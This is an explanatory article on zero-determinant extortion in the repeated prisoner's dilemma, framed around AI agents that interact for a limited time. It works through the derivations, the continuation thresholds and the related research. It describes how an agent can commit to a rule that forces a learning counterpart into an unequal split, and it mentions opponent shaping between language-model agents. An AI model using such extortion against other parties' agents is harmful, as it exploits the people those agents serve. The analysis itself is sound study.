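# Zero-determinant extortion between AI agents that interact for a limited time

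## What is extortion in a repeated game, and in what ways can an interaction be bounded?

Zero-determinant extortion is a way of playing a repeated game that makes one player's gain a fixed multiple of the other player's, whatever the other player does. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered it in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two self-interested parties who would both profit from cooperating but are each tempted not to. They derived it for a game that never ends, in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012).

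Real interactions end, including those between AI agents, which have begun to trade with each other on people's behalf. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees an AI agent each, with $100 to spend, and opened a marketplace for one week. The agents made 186 deals for real goods, with no human intervention once trading began. They haggled in ordinary language and were not playing a prisoner's dilemma, but the setting is relevant here because two programs with conflicting interests had limited time to deal with each other.

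### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In one round of the game, two players, X and Y, each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Suppose two software agents have split the job of checking a dataset. An agent cooperates if it checks its own half carefully, and defects if it skimps and relies on the other's work. The payoffs below are the most common in the literature.

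| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | X gets R = 3, Y gets R = 3 | X gets S = 0, Y gets T = 5 |
| X defects | X gets T = 5, Y gets S = 0 | X gets P = 1, Y gets P = 1 |

If Y cooperates, X earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Y defects, X earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. X does better by defecting either way, and the same is true for Y, so two players who reason like this end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation earns more than taking turns exploiting each other (with these numbers, 3 a round against 2.5).

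Repetition can change the answer, because a player can punish a defection in later rounds. Let w, the continuation probability, be the chance that another round follows the present one, and suppose Y cooperates until X first defects and then always defects. By defecting now, X gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w), so X no longer gains overall by defecting once w reaches 0.5. In general the cut-off is (T − R)/(T − P), a condition that *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2017) also cites.

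Cooperation is only one of the outcomes that repetition makes stable. The folk theorem, a family of results, shows that a sufficiently long game has many equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out that one player gets more than the other in most of these equilibria. Unequal splits were therefore already known in 2012, when Press and Dyson added a rule by which a single player can fix a relationship between the two payoffs without the other's consent.

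Their rules are memory-one strategies, in which a player's move depends only on the last round. Five probabilities define such a strategy: p0, the chance of cooperating in the first round, and p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, the chances of cooperating after each possible outcome, with the player's own move written first. Tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move, has p0 = 1 and the four values (1, 0, 1, 0). Always defecting sets all five to 0. Values between 0 and 1 mean that the player randomizes.

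### Extortion, threats and winning

Call a player's surplus its average payoff per round minus P, the 1 that mutual defection would bring. An extortionate strategy forces the relation

π_X − 1 = χ(π_Y − 1), with χ > 1,

where π_X and π_Y are the average payoffs of the extortioner X and the target Y, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, a target that averages 1.5 leaves the extortioner with 2.5, and a target that works its way up to 1.8 lifts the extortioner to 3.4. The target can also defect in every round, so that both surpluses are zero, and three times zero is zero. So the extortioner dictates the ratio but not the amounts. Strategies that force a linear relation of this sort are called zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, after a step in Press and Dyson's algebra. Tit-for-tat is the fair case, χ = 1, at least when play has no end.

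Everyday extortion relies on what *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) calls "explicit forces and threats". In a repeated game, a player can extort implicitly through its pattern of moves, without announcing anything. An agent that writes "accept 60/40 or I stop delivering" to its trading partner has made a threat, but it forces a payoff relation only if its later moves follow a rule that enforces one.

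Extortion is also not the same as coming out ahead. Shulman (2012) wrote *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* partly out of annoyance at commentary that confused the two. Shulman describes a computer tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin in which a strategy that enforces χ = 2 came second in matches won, behind always defecting, and second to last in total points. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it did well in the earlier tournaments that made it famous because it had many high-scoring ties.

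If the target cooperates in a fraction f of the rounds, a player who always defects averages 1 + 4f and the target averages 1 − f, so the defector never does worse. But each act of cooperation lowers the target's payoff, so a target that learns from its payoffs will learn to stop cooperating. Under extortion the two players' surpluses rise together, and the target can raise its own only by raising the extortioner's more. That gives a self-interested target a reason to concede, which is why extortion might be profitable where plain defection isn't.

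### Commitment

The extortioner has to keep to its rule while the target resists, or the target won't concede. Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of target. An "evolutionary" target adjusts its play to raise its own score without considering the other player's reasons. Against it, the extortioner, X, can set its strategy and do nothing more. The other kind has a theory of mind and supposes that X might change strategy in response to its play. It may refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, even though this lowers both players' scores. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

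Whether that refusal makes sense depends on whether the extortioner is there to respond to it. In an essay for Inference (2021), Press imagines an extortioner who has left her strategy running and gone away, so the target can only hurt itself by resisting. The mathematician Ethan Akin objects in a letter to Inference (2021) that the target can also commit, to a strategy that offers full cooperation and otherwise holds both players' payoffs below 3. Akin finds this threat more credible than the extortioner's, because the extortioner can get 3 by giving way and the target cannot. If both sides commit to extortion, both surpluses fall to zero.

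Software makes commitment easy in one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), in its current revision, describes a line of work that treats a strategy as a program, an "action protocol" that its owner cannot revoke during play. An operator who deploys an agent with fixed behaviour and doesn't watch it is in much the same position as Press's absent player. The target still has to learn that the agent's behaviour is fixed, and unless it can read the agent's code, it can only infer this from the record of play. Akin notes that in an endless game the target can use the early rounds to learn this without affecting its long-run average payoff, because no finite number of rounds changes that average. In a short game, the early rounds account for a good part of the total payoff.

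### Four ways an interaction can be bounded

In most theoretical work on games that end, the end is random. After each round, the game continues with probability w and stops otherwise. For example, a buyer's agent might order labelled data from a seller's agent in batches. If the project has a 20% chance of being cancelled after each batch, w = 0.8. The expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w), which gives 2 rounds for w = 0.5, 5 for w = 0.8 and 100 for w = 0.99. Language models can do this conversion. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini faced a 25% chance of the game ending after each round. It wrote that this meant four rounds on average "from any given point" and decided against a quick defection.

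These figures are averages, and the lengths of individual encounters vary widely. At w = 0.8 one encounter in five stops after a single round, and at w = 0.99 half of all encounters are over by round 69. The process is also memoryless, so a pair that has already played fifty rounds can expect as many more as a pair that has just met. Payoffs in such a game are expected payoffs per round, in which the first round has a weight of 1 − w, the second (1 − w)w, and so on. The opening move therefore accounts for a fifth of the average at w = 0.8 and a hundredth at w = 0.99. Researchers often treat w as a discount on later payoffs instead of a chance of continuing and call it the discount factor, but the mathematics is nearly the same.

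When both agents know which round is last, cooperation can unravel through backward induction. Suppose a contract provides for exactly ten deliveries. At the tenth, neither agent has future deliveries to protect, so both defect. At the ninth, both know that nothing they do can change the tenth, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier delivery, back to the first. Cooperation can also unravel if the agents know only an upper limit on the number of rounds, provided that each knows the other knows it. Cooperation in an agent market that closes on Friday may therefore unravel even if nobody knows how many trades will take place before then.

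However, the argument assumes that each player is certain the other is rational, and remains certain even after watching the other cooperate for many rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games of indeterminate length, except in the final few rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a language model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when given a continuation probability than when given a last round, but that no model in the study carried out the backward reasoning.

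The agents may also disagree about when the interaction will end, or be wrong about it. For example, two agents might share a queue of support tickets, where one has seen that its operator's budget will run out after thirty tickets and the other assumes that the arrangement is open-ended. Experiments often create such gaps. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), every game lasts thirty rounds, but the prompt indicates only that there is a good chance of another round. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) ran fixed games of fifteen rounds without telling the models the length, and its first version compared their cooperation with the backward-induction prediction. The second version withdrew that comparison because players who don't know the length aren't playing a game with a known end. In extortion, the actual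 chance of another round determines what payoffs a rule produces, but a target that reasons ahead decides whether to concede based on the chance it believes in.

Finally, two agents may have few encounters, however long each one is. An encounter here means one repeated game of one or more rounds between the same pair. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's agent once a quarter, and the retailer retrains its agent after each negotiation. In a year, the purchasing agent gets three updates that can affect a later negotiation. Four encounters at w = 0.99 and a hundred at w = 0.75 both total 400 expected rounds, but the learner has only three chances to change its strategy between encounters in the first case, compared with 99 in the second.

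### Three kinds of target

How much a small number of encounters matters depends on the kind of agent being extorted. A fixed target follows one rule throughout, so it cannot give in. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) includes such players in its training pool as "tabular agents", each defined by five numbers, like the memory-one strategies above. Tit-for-tat is also a fixed target, and Shulman points out that its copying leads to a cycle of mutual defection against an extortioner, who then gets almost nothing.

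Other targets learn between encounters, through changes to their weights or policy. The usual example is the naive learner, which adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff and treats the other agent as a fixed part of its environment. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) model the interaction as a series of "inner episodes" (here called encounters). The naive learner updates its policy after each episode, and a second agent, which remembers the whole series, chooses its moves partly for their effect on those updates. This is called opponent shaping, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) demonstrated it between language-model agents that interacted only by playing each other. Practical learners need more than one game to learn from, so Meulemans and colleagues let theirs update on a batch of episodes played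 in parallel, which reduces the effect of each of the shaper's moves as the batch grows.

The last kind of target learns in context, adapting within an encounter by reading the history so far, without changing its weights. Weis and colleagues trained sequence models against varied opponents and found that the models learned to identify an opponent and shift to a best response within a single 100-round game. Such an agent can give in to extortion during its first encounter. The number of rounds therefore limits both what the extortioner can enforce and how much the target has time to learn. The same agent can learn both in context and through weight updates, as the models of Weis and colleagues did during training.

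The power of extortion in a bounded interaction therefore depends on which payoff ratios a player can impose on every possible opponent, given the probability of another round, and on which player gives in. Ichinose and Masuda show that exact extortion requires this probability to reach a threshold. A ratio of three to one gains the extortioner nothing while the target keeps defecting, so the target must be able to learn, have enough rounds or encounters to do so, and give in before the extortioner does.

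## How can one player force an unequal split when play has no end?

The opening rounds of an endless game don't affect the average payoffs, so p0 drops out and only p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD matter in X's strategy. Press and Dyson showed how X can choose these four numbers to fix the ratio between the two surpluses. Because play has no end, X has no threshold to meet and can choose any ratio.

### The vanishing determinant

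Press and Dyson's proof begins by assuming that Y also remembers only the last round. The probabilities of the four possible outcomes in the next round then depend only on the outcome of the current one. This makes the game a Markov chain, and standard methods give the long-run share of rounds with each outcome.

Now let f be any quantity that depends on the outcome of a round, for instance X's surplus minus three times Y's. Press and Dyson found that the long-run average of f is proportional to the determinant of a four-by-four table. A determinant is a single number that one calculates from such a table, and it is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. One column of this table depends only on Y's strategy, another lists the values of f, and a third depends only on X's strategy:

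(p_CC − 1, p_CD − 1, p_DC, p_DD)

X can choose its probabilities so that this column is a multiple of the column for f. The determinant is then zero whatever Y's column contains, so the average of f is also zero. If f is X's surplus minus three times Y's, X has forced its average surplus to be three times Y's.

### A proof by addition

A simpler proof needs no determinants and makes no assumption about Y. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) gave it for the whole family of strategies in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, and Akin (2012) restated it in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

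The proof tracks the probability that X cooperates. If a round ends in CC, X has just cooperated, so this probability goes from 1 to p_CC in the next round, a change of p_CC − 1. After CD, the change is p_CD − 1. After DC or DD, X has just defected, so the probability goes from 0 to p_DC or p_DD. These four changes, written together as p − (1, 1, 0, 0), form X's column in the determinant.

Let c_n be the overall probability that X cooperates in round n, and let v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD be the probabilities of the four outcomes in that round. Averaging the changes over the outcomes gives

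c_(n+1) − c_n = v_CC (p_CC − 1) + v_CD (p_CD − 1) + v_DC p_DC + v_DD p_DD.

If we add up this equation for rounds 1 to N, the intermediate terms on the left cancel, leaving c_(N+1) − c_1. This is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and dividing it by N gives a number that shrinks to zero as N grows. The long-run average of the right-hand side is therefore also zero.

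X only has to make the four changes proportional to something worth controlling. The payoffs in the order CC, CD, DC, DD are S_X = (3, 0, 5, 1) for X and S_Y = (3, 5, 0, 1) for Y. X picks a positive number φ (phi) and sets

p − (1, 1, 0, 0) = φ[(S_X − P) − χ(S_Y − P)],

where subtracting P means subtracting 1 from every entry. The left side has a long-run average of zero, so the right side must too, and its average is φ[(π_X − 1) − χ(π_Y − 1)]. Since φ isn't zero, π_X − 1 = χ(π_Y − 1), which is the extortion relation.

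Y's strategy affects how often each outcome occurs, but the proof uses only how X responds to each outcome, which Y's strategy doesn't affect. Y therefore can't escape the relation by remembering the whole history or changing its rule every round. Press and Dyson showed the same thing with separate arguments. They point out that an opponent's use of older history is just a peculiar random number generator to a player who remembers only one round. A long memory can still help Y work out what X is doing and decide how much to cooperate.

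### A three-to-one strategy

Take χ = 3 and φ = 1/13. The table shows how the four probabilities follow from the payoffs.

| Last round (X's move first) | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's surplus − 3 × Y's | X's next chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/13 = 9/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/13 = 0 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/13 = 7/13 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

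One can read the fourth column as X's correction for each round's departure from its three-to-one share. After DC, X has received more than that share, and it returns some of the excess by cooperating about half the time. After CD, it has received far too little and defects for certain. The entry for mutual cooperation is harsh because X may punish a partner who cooperated. Both players have just earned 3, but an equal split leaves X short of its three-to-one share, so it defects with probability 4/13.

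Against a target that always cooperates, play moves between CC and DC. X leaves CC with probability 4/13 and returns to it with probability 7/13, so in the long run 7/11 of the rounds are CC and 4/11 are DC. X averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, about 3.73, and Y averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of three to one. Against a target that always defects, X cooperates at most once, in the opening round, so every later round is DD and both average 1.

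A target that alternates between cooperating and defecting, regardless of what X does, better tests whether quick changes can break the relation. When Y cooperates, X always defects, because Y defected in the previous round. When Y defects, X cooperates with probability 7/13. X averages 71/26 (about 2.73) and Y averages 41/26 (about 1.58), so X's surplus is again three times Y's.

The number φ sets how strongly X reacts. For a given χ, it can be anything above 0 up to 1/(4χ + 1), beyond which p_CD would be negative. The largest value for χ = 3 is therefore 1/13. Press and Dyson's example uses half that, φ = 1/26, which gives the milder-looking strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). This strategy forces the same ratio and gives the same payoffs against a target that always cooperates or always defects. Against the alternating target, however, X now averages about 2.62 and Y about 1.54. The choice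 of φ also affects how quickly the payoffs approach the forced ratio. By the telescoping sum, the expected gap between X's average surplus and χ times Y's over N rounds is at most 1/(φN). With φ = 1/13, that bound is 1.3 points after ten rounds and 0.013 after a thousand. With φ = 1/26, it is twice as large.

### Why cooperating is the target's best reply

We can work out how much Y should cooperate from the running account, which has to balance in the long run. Each CC round puts X 4 points short, each CD round 13 points short, and each DC round 7 points ahead.

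Four rounds of DC therefore balance seven rounds of CC. Over these eleven rounds Y collects a surplus of 14 − 4 = 10, or 10/11 per round. Thirteen rounds of DC balance seven rounds of CD, in which Y defects against a cooperating X. Over these twenty rounds Y collects 28 − 13 = 15, or 3/4 per round. Rounds of DD need no balancing and bring no surplus. Whatever Y does, its average surplus is a weighted average of 10/11, 3/4 and 0, so it can't exceed 10/11, which Y reaches by never defecting. It also can't be negative, so Y never averages less than 1 and X never averages less than Y.

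The same calculation works for any χ above 1. Mutual cooperation, with the DC rounds that balance it, earns Y a surplus of 10/(2 + 3χ) per round, and exploiting X earns 3/(1 + χ), which is always less. Press and Dyson give the payoffs when Y cooperates fully as

π_X = (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and π_Y = (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ).

| χ | X's average | Y's average | Y's gain over always defecting | Rounds in which X defects |
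|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 | 36% |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 56% |

X gains less from each further increase in χ. Raising χ from 3 to 10 earns X another 0.40 points a round and cuts Y's reward for giving in by about two-thirds. As χ grows without limit, X's best payoff approaches 13/3, about 4.33, while Y's approaches 1, the same as it gets by always defecting. Their combined payoff also falls as χ rises, because X takes its extra share by defecting while Y cooperates, and such a round yields 5 points in total, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

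### Equalizers, generous strategies and tit-for-tat

The proof works for any linear relation, as long as all four numbers are between 0 and 1. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) describes each strategy in the family by a baseline payoff, which the strategy gets when it plays against itself, and a slope, which is how much the opponent's payoff rises when the player's own rises by one point. An extortioner has a baseline of P and a slope of 1/χ.

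A slope of zero gives an equalizer, a strategy that fixes Y's payoff at any value X chooses from 1 to 3. To give Y exactly 2, for example, X can play (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). Y then averages 2 whether it always cooperates or always defects, although X averages 3.67 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Y therefore has no reason to resist or help an equalizer. X can't fix its own payoff in the same way, because the only candidate is (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats X's opening move forever and lets Y determine the result. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gave the general formula, with the same proof by addition, fifteen years before Press and Dyson. Press found equalizers independently and by accident. In an Edge discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (Press and Dyson,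 2012), he recalls that his search program kept crashing because it assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score. Dyson worked out the general equations within a day.

Generous strategies take mutual cooperation as the baseline, so that π_X − 3 = χ(π_Y − 3). Because the players can't both average more than 3, the relation divides a loss: if Y's payoff falls short of 3, X's falls short by χ times as much. With χ = 3, one such strategy is (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11), which always cooperates after its opponent does and sometimes forgives a defection. A permanent defector gets 2.23 from it and leaves it with 0.69, but the defector would have had 3 by cooperating. In the tournament that Shulman describes, a generous strategy with χ = 2 scored about one percentage point more than the best-known forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which itself scored about five points more than tit-for-tat.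 Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated a thousand populations of 100 players who tended to copy successful strategies. All the populations started with extortionate strategies, and on average they evolved towards generous ones. The strategies that held out against every rival were only moderately generous, with χ no higher than (2N − 1)/(N + 1) in a population of N, or just under 2 for large N. (Stewart and Plotkin write χ for the inverse of the factor here.)

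Tit-for-tat has χ = 1, so the baseline cancels out and the relation becomes π_X = π_Y. Setting χ = 1 and φ = 1/5 in the formula for extortion gives tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0), and a smaller φ gives gentler strategies, such as (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0), that also equalize the payoffs. Tit-for-tat lies on the border between extortion and generosity. It guarantees equal payoffs but not high ones. Two tit-for-tat players who open with different moves take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 each, and two who both open with defection average 1.

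### What the result leaves open

Cooperation is the target's best reply, but the target may not find it. Press and Dyson tested numerically whether it would, using χ = 5 and a target, Y, that changed its strategy in small steps, always in a direction that raised its own payoff. They ran ten versions, which differed in how easily Y could change each of its four probabilities. In all ten, X reached its maximum payoff of 3.94 and Y got 1.59. Many further runs ended the same way, but they had no proof that this must happen.

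Such a target starts to cooperate because doing so raises its average score. Suppose both players are defecting, X uses the three-to-one strategy above, and Y cooperates once before going back to defection. Y loses 1 point in the round where it cooperates. With probability 7/13, X cooperates in the next round and Y gets 5 instead of 1, so Y gains an average of 4 × 7/13 − 1 = 15/13 points overall. This gain depends on the payoffs. If T + S were less than 2P (if, say, mutual defection paid 2.6), Y would lose points on average by cooperating once, and a target that changed its strategy only in small steps that raise its score would have no reason to begin. A target that understands the strategy may refuse to cooperate even when cooperating would raise its score.

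The word "evolutionary" in Press and Dyson's title can also mislead. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, who had both worked on equalizers in the 1990s, objected in the Edge discussion that such players "don't evolve but adapt". Evolution happens in populations. As a successful strategy spreads, it meets copies of itself more often, and two extortioners get nothing from each other. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, extortion lasted within a single population only if that population was very small.

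Once the target has given in and cooperates unconditionally, X would earn more by always defecting (5) than by keeping to the three-to-one strategy (3.73). An extortioner who also adapts will therefore be tempted to switch, and the target will then stop cooperating. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that extortioners have to be stubborn. They simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them as two separate populations. Neither could extort the other when both evolved at a similar pace, but when the symbionts evolved faster, the hosts came to extort them and, for the settings reported, took more than 90% of the surplus.

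Even with this result, X can earn less by extorting than by cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, for example, extortion ends in mutual defection, while cooperation would earn X 3 points a round. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) distinguishes competitive strategies from partner strategies. Competitive strategies, such as extortion, never earn less than the opponent. Partner strategies let both players share the gains of full cooperation fairly and penalize an opponent who wants more.

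An extortioner with factor χ earns more than 3 only if its target's surplus is above 2/χ. At χ = 3 that threshold is 0.67 out of a possible 0.91, so the target's payoff has to rise 73% of the way from what it gets by always defecting to what it gets by always cooperating. The alternating target above falls short of this, so X earns 2.73 from it, less than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation. The required share is 0.6 + 0.4/χ, which is 80% at χ = 2 and 64% at χ = 10. If the target's payoff rises less than 60% of the way, the extortioner earns less than it would from mutual cooperation at any χ.

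## How likely must another round be for exact extortion?

With the standard payoffs, X can force an exact extortionate ratio only if the probability w of another round is above 1/2, which means more than two expected rounds. The minimum falls toward two as the ratio gets harsher. A three-to-one split needs at least 3.25 expected rounds, and a split of 1.1 to one needs at least 27. These figures come from the same proof by addition as in the endless game, except that the opening move, which doesn't affect the average payoffs in an endless game, now has a weight of 1 − w in each player's payoff.

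### The strategy when play may stop

As before, c_n is the probability that X cooperates in round n, so c_1 = p0. Round n has weight (1 − w)w^(n−1). If we multiply c_n − w·c_(n+1) by the weight of round n and sum over all rounds, the c_2 terms from the first and second rounds cancel, as do the terms in c_3 and beyond, and only (1 − w)p0 remains.

In the endless game this remainder shrank to zero. Here it doesn't, so X has to allow for it. The condition for extortion becomes

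w·p + (1 − w)p0 − (1, 1, 0, 0) = φ[(S_X − P) − χ(S_Y − P)],

where (1 − w)p0 goes into each of the four entries. Setting w = 1 gives back the endless formula. With the standard payoffs, the four entries are

w·p_CC = 1 − 2(χ − 1)φ − (1 − w)p0
w·p_CD = 1 − (4χ + 1)φ − (1 − w)p0
w·p_DC = (χ + 4)φ − (1 − w)p0
w·p_DD = −(1 − w)p0.

In the last line, the left side can't be negative and the right side can't be positive, so both are zero. As Ichinose and Masuda point out, an extortioner must therefore open with defection (p0 = 0) and never cooperate after mutual defection (p_DD = 0). If Y always defects, cooperating even once would lose X a point and gain Y four. X could never make up the difference because Y never cooperates, so the extortion relation would fail. Any cooperation therefore has to start with the target.

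Once p0 is zero, the other three probabilities equal their values in the endless game divided by w. For χ = 3 and φ = 1/13, the strategy for the endless game is (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0). At w = 0.8 it becomes (45/52, 0, 35/52, 0), so X cooperates after DC about 67% of the time, up from 54%. X must cooperate more often because the next round, in which it would return its excess, does not happen one time in five.

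Without this adjustment, X can't enforce a fixed ratio. Suppose X opens with defection but otherwise uses the endless strategy unchanged at w = 0.8. X's surplus is then 6.4 times the target's if the target always cooperates, and 4.9 times if the target alternates, starting with cooperation. Both ratios are harsher than X intended, and they differ because they depend on what the target does. With the adjusted strategy, the ratio is three in both cases. An extortioner therefore has to know w, or at least have a good estimate of it.

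### From probabilities to a threshold

All of X's probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and this is where the threshold comes from. Two of the limits conflict when w is low. To keep p_CC from exceeding 1, φ must be at least (1 − w)/[2(χ − 1)]. To keep p_CD from falling below 0, φ can be at most 1/(4χ + 1). A suitable φ exists only if the first number is no larger than the second, which gives

w ≥ 1 − 2(χ − 1)/(4χ + 1).

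In the running account from the endless game, with χ = 3, each CC round leaves X 4 points short of its three-to-one share, and each CD round leaves it 13 points short. By the same cancellation as above, the expected total from any round in which X cooperates to the end of the encounter is a shortfall of 1/φ, whatever Y does. If Y defects from that round on, the shortfall is at least 13, because X falls 13 points short in the first round, before it can react. If Y cooperates from that round on, the shortfall is at most 4 per round, or 4/(1 − w) in expectation. Both totals equal 1/φ, so 4/(1 − w) must be at least 13. The encounter must therefore last at least 13/4 = 3.25 rounds on average, that is, w must be at least 9/13.

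p_DC can't exceed 1 either, which sets another lower limit on w. For χ = 3, X is 7 points ahead after a DC round and has to return them by cooperating later, if there is a later round. This requires only w ≥ 7/11, which is less than the 9/13 already required. With the standard payoffs, this limit is weaker than the other at every χ.

Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, give the minimum for general payoffs. When R + P ≤ S + T, as here, it is

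w_min = 1 − (χ − 1)(R − P)/[(P − S) + χ(T − P)].

When R + P is larger than S + T, the limit on p_DC binds, and the denominator becomes T − χS + (χ − 1)R. The table gives the values for the standard payoffs. Its last column shows how many more points a target can expect over a whole encounter of the minimum length by always cooperating instead of always defecting.

| χ | Minimum w | Expected rounds | Target's average if it always cooperates | Target's total gain per encounter |
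|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.963 | 27 | 2.89 | 50.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.857 | 7 | 2.54 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.692 | 3.25 | 1.91 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.561 | 2.28 | 1.31 | 0.7 |
| no limit | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For a given χ, the target Y's average payoff is the same as in the endless game. If Y always cooperates, every round is CC or DC, and only one mixture of these produces the required ratio. The length of the game determines whether X can force that mixture, but doesn't change the mixture itself.

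These are expected payoffs, and the payoffs in a single encounter can be quite different. At w = 9/13, 31% of encounters end after the first round, in which the extortioner defects. If the target cooperates in that round, it gets 0 and the extortioner gets 5. The three-to-one ratio holds between the two players' expected surpluses, so one would see it only by adding up their surpluses over many encounters.

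### The threshold for the whole family

As χ grows, the minimum w falls towards 1/2 without reaching it. Some form of extortion is therefore possible whenever w is above 1/2, and none is possible at 1/2 or below. For general payoffs, Ichinose and Masuda show that extortioners exist if and only if

w > max[(T − R)/(T − P), (P − S)/(R − S)].

With the standard payoffs, the two terms are 1/2 and 1/3. Generous strategies, which take mutual cooperation as their baseline, exist under the same condition. Their requirements are the reverse of extortion's. They must open with cooperation and always cooperate after mutual cooperation, because a single defection against a target that always cooperates would give X more than 3.

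Equalizers, which fix Y's payoff, can exist at the threshold, w = 1/2, but only with the probabilities (1, 0, 1/2, 0). These give Y an average of 1 + 2p0 no matter how Y plays, so Y gets 1 if X opens with defection and 3 if X opens with cooperation. Extortion approaches the version that opens with defection as χ grows without limit.

Ichinose and Masuda conjectured that all zero-determinant strategies share this threshold. Dimou and McAvoy's formula supports this conjecture for positive slopes. The formula does not depend on the baseline, so for a given χ above 1 the minimum w is the same for extortion, generosity and every baseline between P and R.

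Ichinose and Masuda also proved that the only other way a memory-one player can force a linear relation is to cooperate with the same probability in every round, regardless of what has happened. Always defecting, for example, forces π_X − 1 = −4(π_Y − 1) at any w, even in a single round. The factor is negative, so the target has no reason to cooperate. Extortion needs a positive factor, which requires further rounds.

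In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe and colleagues had already defined zero-determinant strategies for games with a random end, and Ichinose and Masuda's solutions match that definition. Ichinose and Masuda added the threshold for a general prisoner's dilemma. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces*, had already found thresholds for the donation game, a simpler version of the prisoner's dilemma, and had shown that players don't need to be limited to two actions.

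### Why mild extortion is the first to go

The table shows that a short game rules out the mild ratios and leaves only the harsher ones. At w = 0.8, as in the earlier example of a buyer's agent ordering data in batches, the mildest ratio that X can force exactly is 1.83, and a target that always cooperates gets 2.33 per round. At w = 0.6, the mildest ratio is 6 and the target gets 1.5. In general, the mildest ratio is (3 − w)/(4w − 2) with the standard payoffs.

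The donation game makes the reason clearest. A player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. If b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation brings 2 each, mutual defection brings 0, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with −1. Suppose X wants three times Y's payoff, and keeps an account of its own payoff minus three times Y's. Each time Y cooperates, X gains 3 and Y loses 1, so the account rises by 6. Each time X cooperates, X loses 1 and Y gains 3, so the account falls by 10. X can cancel Y's move by cooperating in the next round, but that round takes place only with probability w. X therefore needs 10w ≥ 6, or w ≥ 0.6. For any χ, the condition is

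w ≥ (χc + b)/(χb + c),

which is McAvoy and Hauert's threshold. As χ falls towards 1, the two players' moves come closer to having the same effect on the account (4 points each at χ = 1), so X needs to be almost certain of another round.

| χ | Minimum w for b = 3, c = 1 | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.953 | 21.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.419 | 1.72 |
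| no limit | 0.333 | 1.5 |

At the minimum w, X must always answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, which is tit-for-tat with an opening defection. At w = 0.6, this strategy extorts at exactly three to one. If Y always cooperates, X gets 3 and Y gets −1 in the first round, and both get 2 in every later round, so all of X's extra share comes from the first round. X averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, and Y averages 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.8.

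The same player is far less extortionate in a longer game, because the two players earn the same in the later rounds, which dilutes the effect of the opening defection. It forces a ratio of 13 at w = 0.4, 1.24 at w = 0.9, and only 1.02 at w = 0.99. An extortioner has to open with defection, so it can't force a lower ratio than these, though it can force a higher one by defecting again later.

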